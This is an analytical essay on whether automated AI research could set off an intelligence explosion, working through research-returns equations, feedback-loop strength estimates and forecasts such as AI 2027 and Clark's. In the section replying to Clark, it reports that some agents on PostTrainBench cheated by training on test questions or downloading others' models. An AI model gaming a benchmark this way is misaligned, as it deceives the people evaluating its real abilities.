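An AI also rarely needs a perfect answer. Finding the shortest route through many cities is famously hard, yet researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Small advantages can also have large effects. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and Branwen thinks each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but humans still went to the moon.

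These are good reasons to doubt that computational complexity will keep AI weak, but they only partly answer the complexity brake argument. Adding computing power can overcome diminishing returns as long as there is more to add, but self-sustaining acceleration by definition has to work without hardware growth.

### When AI manages the complexity

Much of the argument that complexity slows progress rests on the limits of human attention and memory, and AI may be able to handle complicated systems more easily than people can. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

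GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from Engineer's Codex, one engineer led most of this work with a team's support and put the AI cost at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Programs of this size have far more possible interactions than anyone could check by hand. The rewrites are strong evidence that complexity slowed progress partly because people were managing it.

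The rewrites are also a favourable case. The old program already shows what the new one should do, so an AI can compare the two and quickly correct its mistakes. A researcher who combines two new training methods has no finished model for comparison, and may need an expensive experiment to discover that the methods interfere. AI clearly makes complexity easier to handle where checking is quick, but the rewrites are little evidence about work where checking is slow.

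AI might still reduce the complexity of AI development indirectly. A company that can rewrite its training software in weeks does not have to keep years of accumulated patches. But companies may also write more code when writing it takes less effort. Nobody has established which effect is larger.

### Does rising spending refute an explosion?

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the rising cost of progress refutes the intelligence explosion. The argument is that if AI were improving itself, each improvement should take less effort than the last. But El Louadi reports that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion in about five years, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

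MMLU is a bad measure for this purpose because scores cannot exceed 100%. A model that goes from 50% to 66.1% eliminates about 32% of its errors, while one that goes from 90% to 93.6% gains fewer points but eliminates 36%. AI also did little of the research for most of those years, so the figures mainly reflect how hard people found it to improve AI.

The argument would fail even with better data, because an intelligence explosion can happen even if improvements get harder. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, which would be a severe complexity brake. If each doubling also triples the amount of research that AI can do in a month, successive doublings take 12 months, then 8, then a little over 5, so progress accelerates. If the work needed for each doubling rises just as fast but each doubling increases AI's monthly research by only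 50%, they take 12 months, then 16, then 21, so progress slows down.

Rising budgets are just as ambiguous. A company may spend more on research because it must do so to keep improving, or because research has become so productive that more of it is worth funding.

Newman proposes a more careful test that compares the pace of improvement with the growth in spending. If only exponential growth in investment were sustaining progress, he would count that as evidence against a takeoff, because such growth must eventually end. The test is hard to apply while heavy investment lasts, because nobody can yet observe how much progress would continue without it.

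## The case for an intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that an intelligence explosion could happen even if each advance in AI makes the next one harder. They consider a scenario in which AI systems do all AI research while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Progress would keep speeding up if the number of AI systems doing research on the same chips grew fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of that research. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion.

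In reality, hardware would probably keep growing, which would make an explosion more likely. Leaving that growth out of the analysis tests whether software alone would be enough. New chips take years to reach data centres, while a company can put better software to work almost immediately.

### More researchers on the same chips

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training can then run a huge number of copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) estimates how many. Its authors include Eth, Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

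Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they say this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low.

This assumes that an expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, although they would need less computing power as the software improved.

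They use a simple model to show what could happen next. At first, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to reach it. If the one after that takes 18, the resulting four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows down because each doubling takes longer than the last.

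Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The first three doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Progress speeds up because the workforce doubles each time, while the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two. If the work grew by more than that, progress would slow down.

### The equation of research progress

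Economists have an equation for this contest between effort and difficulty. It extends the one that Bloom's team used for chips and crops:

Ȧ = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the software, meaning how much useful work an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Ȧ ("A-dot") is how fast A rises.

R is research effort, meaning the number of researchers at work, human or AI, and it replaces the earlier H. δ is again a constant.

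λ (lambda) is an elasticity that allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they fall short of that, because they get in one another's way or try the same things.

β again measures how quickly research gets harder. The exponent on A is 1−β, rather than just −β, because improvements to software tend to come as percentages. A 10% improvement adds twice as much to A when A is already twice as high.

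Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

With human researchers, R depends on how many people a company hires. With AI researchers on a fixed number of chips, it depends on the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A, and letting δ absorb the constant of proportion, gives:

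growth rate = δ × A^λ × A^(−β) = δ × A^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. As A rises, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays the same if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research. If research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, efficiency (A) eventually grows at r times that rate. So r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If cumulative effort has been doubling every two years and efficiency every year, r is 2.

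The derivation relies heavily on the assumption that R grows in proportion to A. This is reasonable when an improvement makes a model cheaper to run, but less clearly so when it makes a model more capable, because someone then has to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable" in that case.

### How r changes the doubling times

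Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, then λ is also 1.2, and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. The doublings take 12 months, then 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 and so on. These intervals shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into about 93 months.

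If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. The first four doublings take 12, 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months, and the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue.

An observer who saw only the first two doublings could easily mistake one value of r for another. The difference is clear by a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, which takes nearly six years if r is 1.2, ten years if r is 1, and about 20 years if r is 0.8.

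The speed also depends on λ and β separately. In the example, a λ of 1.2 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, which is unusual. If λ is 1 and β is about 0.83, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, and the series of doublings ends after about 110 months.

No real system could complete the series. After 40 doublings the software would be about a trillion times as efficient, and the next doubling would take less than a day and a half. Any task needs some minimum number of operations, so efficiency has a ceiling. As the software approaches that ceiling, further gains become harder to find, so β rises until r falls below 1 and the doublings get longer again.

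Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, but they see no reason for the ceiling to be just above human level. Being the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science does not make humans the most intelligent species possible. Training the first fully automated researchers will also probably take far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that there is a lot of room to improve.

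In their own illustrations, they start with a much faster doubling. They put the doubling time for software efficiency in 2025 at about six months, and guess that a huge increase in researchers would cut it to a month or two. They also set λ to 1, which ignores duplicated effort. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and under 8 days.

If r is 0.7 instead, successive doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, yet the software still becomes 32 times as efficient in 300 days. Even a loop that gradually dies out could therefore bring a year of very rapid change.

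### Estimates of r

Most of Eth and Davidson's estimates come from Epoch AI. The most relevant is for computer vision, where the efficiency of image recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and got a central estimate for r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

The central estimates for other fields were 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within given limits) and 0.8 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson give these estimates less weight because the fields are further from frontier AI.

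They then adjust the figures. Better ways of running or prompting a model multiply the gains from better training methods and might double r. New capabilities might double it again, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. But all the data come from a period when computing power was growing and researchers could keep running larger experiments and look for methods that worked only at the new scale. With hardware fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

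That range extends proportionally as far below 1 as above it. The adjustments are also matters of judgement, and they are as large as the effect Eth and Davidson are trying to detect. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI automates all AI research and people do not intervene. Their evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that diminishing returns do not rule an explosion out.

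Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

These estimates are very uncertain too, and two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. The average λ also looks suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated effort should make it less than twice as fast. A likely explanation is that computing power was growing over the same period and the estimates of λ include some of its effect. Chan and colleagues warn about this problem, noting that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings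 large gains only when there is a lot of computing power to use it with.

Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most leave out progress in post-training, and a genius may achieve things that no number of mediocre researchers could. The available figures also measure how efficiently a model can be trained, while the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can support depends on how efficiently a model can be run. Nobody knows whether r is the same for both.

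### How long a generation takes

Training runs can last for months, which limits the speed of self-improvement if each improvement needs a new run. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. As long as each run is shorter than the last, they expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

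The equation of research progress treats improvement as continuous, but AI models arrive in generations. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord proves that growth becomes vertical only if the times between generations add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit.

Both conditions must be met, and exceeding one cannot make up for failing the other. Making each run shorter than the last is not enough, because if the second run takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time is still infinite. If each run takes half as long as the one before it, the total time is finite, and even the same small gain from every generation is enough.

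Ord doubts that the time each improvement loop takes can shrink towards zero. An AI may take seconds to rewrite the software that lets it use tools. But quick loops like this change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements unless the model itself gets better. Better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. Growth would speed up while AI replaced people and shortened each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, capability could grow at a very fast but constant percentage rate before eventually leveling off. This makes a literal singularity less likely, but the pace could still be worrying. Even a constant tenfold speedup in progress would bring a decade's worth of advances each year.

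Ord also cautions that even a precise estimate of r would describe only the range of progress already observed, and the returns could rise or fall beyond it. He still counts returns above the threshold as evidence for an explosion and returns below it as evidence against one. He adds that this kind of model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on becoming smarter.

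### AI 2027

AI 2027, the scenario that first drew Lambert's criticism, describes this loop going fast. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how fast it could go with no increase in training compute. They begin by assuming that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027. This AI does the job of the company's best programmer 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies of it for every human researcher.

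They then ask how long people working alone would need to reach each further milestone, and how much AI would speed them up. Writing code would become about 100 times faster, but software progress only five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed of software progress compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
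|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years, unless the coder is already a superhuman researcher |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – |

The forecast depends heavily on the speed-up, because in the second step AI has to do 19 years of human research in about four months. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The estimate of 95 years of human work has an 80% interval of 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

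The starting date also differed from Lifland's best guess. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), an update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, he says his median for the superhuman coder had been 2030. The update corrects a mistake in the model behind the dates, which had assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, ignoring diminishing returns. This correction and other changes made the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later.

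The group also became less confident in a runaway loop. In the original takeoff model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The new model focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If only research taste improves after full automation, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, but the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations.

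In the revised model of some of the best-known believers in a fast takeoff, software improvements alone usually fail to sustain the acceleration, though growth in computing power partly compensates. Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of the full automation of coding, and a 60% chance within three years.

Their dates have since moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and a later update shortened the group's timelines slightly more.

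### Clark's forecast

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but says he based this estimate mainly on public information. He puts the chance for 2027 at 30%.

Clark's main argument is that AI research is mostly engineering. Researchers take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks and fix it. Occasionally someone has an idea as important as the transformer, but Clark thinks AI could automate its own development without such ideas, although more slowly.

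He supports this with results from many benchmarks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the code for training a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On PostTrainBench, where AI agents post-train small models, the best agents scored 25–28%, while the versions made by human experts scored 51%.

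Clark concedes that AI has not yet shown the creativity that research may need, so his figure for 2027 is lower. He says that if nobody has automated AI research by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix.

*Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, a reply to Clark, puts the chance below 10% but considers it possible by 2036. It argues that automating many parts of AI engineering is much easier than automating the whole process. Someone still has to choose research directions, divide scarce computing power and decide which ambiguous results to trust. Small errors can also build up over a long project. On PostTrainBench, some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading models that others had trained.

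The two forecasts make the disagreement look larger than it is, because they use different standards. Clark's standard is whether a system could plausibly build a successor, while the standard in the reply is whether it could do so reliably enough for a company to stop depending on people. A company might meet the first standard years before the second.

Clark's forecast also covers only automation, not what follows it. If he is right about 2028 and r is 0.7, progress will speed up and then gradually slow.

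### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were in academia, and the rest were at other companies or non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. These results are compatible, because a person can worry about an outcome without thinking it likely.

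Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected obstacles that would need conceptual breakthroughs. One person from a frontier company said insiders had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that the companies have an incentive to impress investors. Fifteen participants, including believers and doubters, distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

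The sample cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through personal recommendations and professional contacts. They also told participants that an intelligence explosion would result in "exponential growth", so some may have pictured growth at a steady percentage rate rather than an accelerating one.

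*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise found no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. It warns that new data may not settle the question, because the experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

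## How strong the feedback loop has to be

Eth and Davidson's test, whether r is above 1, assumes that research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists replaced that assumption with two links that researchers can try to measure separately. Their loop strength is a single number for how large a further gain an efficiency gain produces on the next pass through the feedback loop. If staff and hardware stop growing, progress keeps speeding up when the loop strength is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

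If they are right, the outcome depends on how strong the feedback loop is. A fast takeoff could happen even if Lambert is correct that friction is everywhere, and an explosion might not follow even if Eth and Davidson are correct that existing chips could run huge numbers of AI researchers.

### Deriving the condition

An efficiency gain lets a company train a more capable model with the same compute. The better model adds to the company's research effort, which combines the work of people and AI systems with the experiments they run. More research effort then produces further efficiency gains.

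Let C stand for capability, and keep A for efficiency and R for research effort. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capability by n%, and that 1% more capability raises research effort by m%. Then C grows in proportion to A^n, and R in proportion to C^m, which is A^(mn). Putting this into the equation of research progress gives:

growth rate = δ × A^(λmn) × A^(−β) = δ × A^(λmn−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λmn is greater than β. Since r is λ/β, dividing by β turns this into:

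r × m × n > 1

In words, the condition is:

(return to research) × (research effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to efficiency) > 1

Eth and Davidson's test is the special case in which m × n equals 1.

Suppose λ and β are both 1, so r is 1, and suppose n is 1.5 and m is 0.5. The loop strength is then 0.75. When efficiency doubles, the model becomes about 2.8 times as capable and research effort rises about 1.7-fold. But the next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes about 1.2 times as long. If m were 0.8, the loop strength would be 1.2. Research effort would then rise 2.3-fold, and the next doubling would take 0.87 times as long.

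All three factors can change, so the loop's strength could rise above 1 for a while and then fall back below it, for instance if AI quickly improved one part of model training and then ran out of gains there.

A loop strength below 1 can still make progress much faster. Suppose growth in staff and chips alone would make efficiency grow at a steady rate, and the loop strength is 0.5. The feedback adds half as much growth again, that extra growth adds half of itself, and so on. The series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 2, so efficiency eventually grows twice as fast as it would without AI. At a loop strength of 0.9, it grows ten times as fast. The growth rate then levels off and holds only while staff and chips keep growing, but people inside the company could easily mistake the speed-up for the start of a runaway.

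The condition also leaves out economic feedback. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the software loop, so the total could exceed 1 even if software alone fell short. They did not estimate the total, because the economic loops are slower and the evidence is thin. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

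### Constant losses and growing losses

"Lossy" self-improvement is easy to write as an equation using the model, though neither Lambert nor Cunningham and colleagues do so. The model also shows how fast a loss has to grow to end an acceleration.

In a loop where λ, m and n are all 1 and r is 1.2, a first doubling of efficiency that takes 12 months is followed by doublings that take 10.7, 9.5 and 8.5 months.

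If friction wastes 30% of the research effort, however capable the AI becomes, then R = 0.7 × C. The factor of 0.7 reduces δ but doesn't change the exponents. The doublings now take 17.1, 15.3, 13.6 and 12.1 months. Each is still 11% shorter than the one before, but they all take longer than they would without friction.

If instead R = C^0.7, friction wastes a growing share of the effort: 19% once capability has doubled, half after a tenfold rise, and 87% after a thousandfold rise. The exponent m falls from 1 to 0.7, which lowers the loop strength from 1.2 to 0.84. If the first doubling again takes 12 months, the next three take 13.2, 14.4 and 15.8 months, so progress no longer accelerates.

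Even a growing loss may not stop the acceleration. If r is 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues use, an exponent of 0.7 leaves a loop strength of 1.33. The exponent would have to be below about 0.53 for the acceleration to stop.

Lambert claims in Interconnects that loss and repetition grow with the amount of compute and the number of agents. But estimates of r already include duplicated effort among human researchers, through λ. Repetition among agents would weaken the loop more than those estimates imply only if agents duplicate one another's work more than people do, which is plausible because many agents run on the same model.

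The complexity brake makes improvements harder to find rather than reducing research effort, so it belongs in β. Estimates of r already reflect how quickly AI research became harder in the past. Complexity would push r below those estimates only if research got harder faster than it used to.

Lambert's doubts about automating research judgement imply diminishing returns if the share of work that needs people stays fixed. If people have to do a fifth of the work, research can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Each gain in capability adds less speed as research approaches that limit. But if better models keep taking over parts of that fifth, the limit keeps rising.

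Human control of the chips could cause a constant loss, if managers always waste the same share of computing, or a growing one, if they refuse to give AI systems a larger budget as the systems improve. Lambert expects this friction to have only a minor effect on the pace of improvement, which suggests a constant loss.

Poor organisation is also a constant loss, unless coordination gets worse as the number of agents grows. His doubts about whether companies can afford more research compute don't affect the loop strength, because the condition already assumes fixed hardware.

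Lambert therefore needs at least one friction that gets worse quickly as AI improves. His claim about agents and repetition is the best candidate, but he has not measured how fast the loss grows.

### Where 15% and 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues found estimates for two of the three factors and worked out how large the remaining one would have to be.

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume efficiency tripled every year. Research effort has several inputs, so they average their growth rates, weighting each by its share of spending. They reason that a company that spends well keeps adjusting its budget until the last dollar spent on each input buys the same progress. An input's share of the budget then shows how much 1% more of it would help.

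If a company spends two thirds of its budget on chips, which grow 3.3-fold a year, and a third on staff, which grows 2.5-fold, its research effort grows about threefold. Cunningham and colleagues don't know the real shares, but both inputs have been growing about threefold a year, so they use that figure. Efficiency also triples, so r is 1.

The estimate of r leaves out the computing that runs AI researchers because it was probably a small part of spending in the years covered, but it has since grown quickly. Including it would raise the estimated growth in research effort and so lower r, unless efficiency has also started to grow faster.

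The estimate of n, capability's response to efficiency, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, with C defined so that each additional index point multiplies C by about 2.7. Epoch's data then put n at about 6.5. The choice of unit doesn't affect the overall result, because a different unit would change m and n in opposite directions. The estimate assumes that doubling efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute.

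With r at 1 and n at 6.5, the loop strength exceeds 1 if m is above 0.15, which means one more ECI point must raise research effort by at least about 15%. Anthropic would pass this threshold if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

No study measures that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. In April 2026, Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

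The 9% could easily be too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Other evidence points to smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* in July 2026 that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that researchers are more than twice as productive. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% a point.

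Research effort depends on compute for experiments as well as engineers' work. If the two matter equally, making engineers four times as productive only doubles research effort, and the loop strength falls to 0.28.

But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the loop depends on what the next point is worth. If the first eight points had made no difference and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note published with an earlier version of the paper, they called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

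### What the November figures change

Newer reports put the gain well above fourfold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic staff that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its November investigation of Anthropic.

Cotra reaches a similar figure in another way. Capability comes from both better methods and training compute. If overall progress at Anthropic doubled, as METR estimated, while compute grew as before, the methods must have improved about two to three times as fast. Research also requires compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, so she raises the estimate to about ten times. She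 stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

A 12-fold gain over the same 16 points would make the loop strength almost exactly 1. But the staff were using more capable models than Opus 4.8, so the gain took more than 16 points. If it took 25, for example, the loop strength would be 0.65. If labour is only half of research effort, as in Cotra's calculation, that figure halves. So even a very large gain in researchers' productivity does not show that the loop can sustain itself.

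Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what METR's findings imply for each link in the loop. He now thinks higher capability adds much more research labour than he had believed, but he only slightly raised his estimate of how much that labour adds to total research effort. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks. This evidence does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute will stop the speed-up once research is several times as fast as today.

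Davidson also thinks that a given amount of research effort now produces somewhat more progress, because METR found that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. He argues that if AI contributed little, research itself must have become more productive, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up. Higher research productivity would strengthen the loop too. He concludes that an explosion is more likely than he had thought but "could still go either way".

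### Why Naam's estimate is so much lower

Naam (2026) claims in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The comparison of 15% with 9% implies that less than a doubling would be enough, even though Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the same model by Cunningham and colleagues.

The paper probably gives two ways to estimate how research effort responds to capability. The second uses company spending instead of engineers' reports. It starts with how many extra copies of an AI researcher would be worth as much as a better one. Older estimates imply that one more ECI point is worth about 15–30% more copies. The method then multiplies this percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers.

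No company publishes that share. If it is 10%, one more point adds 1.5–3% to research effort, and the 15% threshold is five to ten times that. This matches Naam's range, although he may have reached it differently.

The spending method gives a low figure because it measures AI's importance by its share of the budget. That is reasonable once a company has bought all the AI work that is worth its price, but misleading while the company is still learning how to use AI. If $1,000 of AI a month makes an engineer twice as productive, the gain is worth far more than $1,000, and it makes sense to buy more. The rapid growth in OpenAI's spending on coding agents suggests that companies are still adjusting.

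The share can also change quickly. The part of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. An estimate made this way at the start of that period would have been a tiny fraction of one made at the end. If one point is worth 30% more copies, the loop strength reaches 1 when AI researchers take up about half the research budget. If it is worth only 15%, the loop strength stays just below 1 even when they take up the whole budget.

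This method also counts only the benefit of better models. When models need less computing to run, a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues show in an appendix that this extra loop could push the total above 1. They think the loop is weak now, because agents given more computing have so far run out of improvements quickly.

Naam's estimate therefore describes how little companies had been spending on AI researchers better than it predicts what those researchers can do. The 9% figure has the opposite weakness, because it relies on engineers' impressions. Naam admits he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

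### How fast efficiency is growing

The other weak point in the calibration is the assumption that efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly gain that range from 1.5 to 10 times. The table shows the loop strength under each estimate, with everything else unchanged, including the fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Resulting loop strength |
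|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.21 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 0.47 |
| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 0.56 |
| All methods, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 0.64 |
| All methods, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 1.18 |

If growth is tenfold a year, the loop would already be strong enough. But if AI's own work produced part of this growth, research effort must have grown more than threefold a year, and r would be lower than in the table.

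The estimates differ partly because some cover only pretraining, while others include post-training and everything else that makes a model better. Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much of the improvement in models comes from extra computing and attribute the rest to better methods. Companies have published little about the training compute of their models since 2024, so recent estimates depend on guesses about it.

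Some methods also help only when training runs are large. One study retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700. The other changes contributed only a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, or about 9% a year. If hardware stopped growing, efficiency might grow far more slowly than it has. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because the runs kept getting larger. With fixed hardware, they might look for different methods.

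Falling prices can make efficiency gains look much larger than they are. The price of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. These figures partly reflect better chips, changes in companies' pricing, and the practice of spending more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. One study of freely downloadable models removed the effect of hardware and attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better methods.

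### Cheaper researchers and better researchers

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks a single measure of research effort hides an important difference. If effort is just a total, enough poor researchers can always replace a great one. Some number of first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks instead.

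In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Getting better at a task AI can already do therefore counts as a gain in efficiency, not capability. The tasks depend on one another, so doing one of them much faster helps only a little unless the others speed up too.

Suppose efficiency improves without limit but AI can do only some of the tasks. People still have to do the others, and research cannot exceed:

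L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the amount of human research labour, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks makes research at most about six times as productive as it is with people alone. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

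Suppose AI learns to do more and more tasks but never becomes more efficient. The same chips have to cover all the extra tasks, so each task gets less computing. A company with 1,000 researchers and AI labour equal to 4,000 more can never have more than the equivalent of 5,000 researchers, however many tasks its AI can do. Making AI more efficient has the same effect as adding AI researchers. Without efficiency gains, the number of researchers is fixed, and a fixed number cannot keep research accelerating as ideas get harder to find.

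For progress to accelerate into an explosion, the efficiency returns and the capability returns must therefore both be above 1. The efficiency returns are r, but measured by the compute needed to run models rather than train them. The capability returns are the number of times the limit in the formula doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Tadepalli combines four studies to estimate that efficiency has grown about 2.5 times a year. The number of research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4 times a year. Comparing the two rates on a logarithmic scale gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

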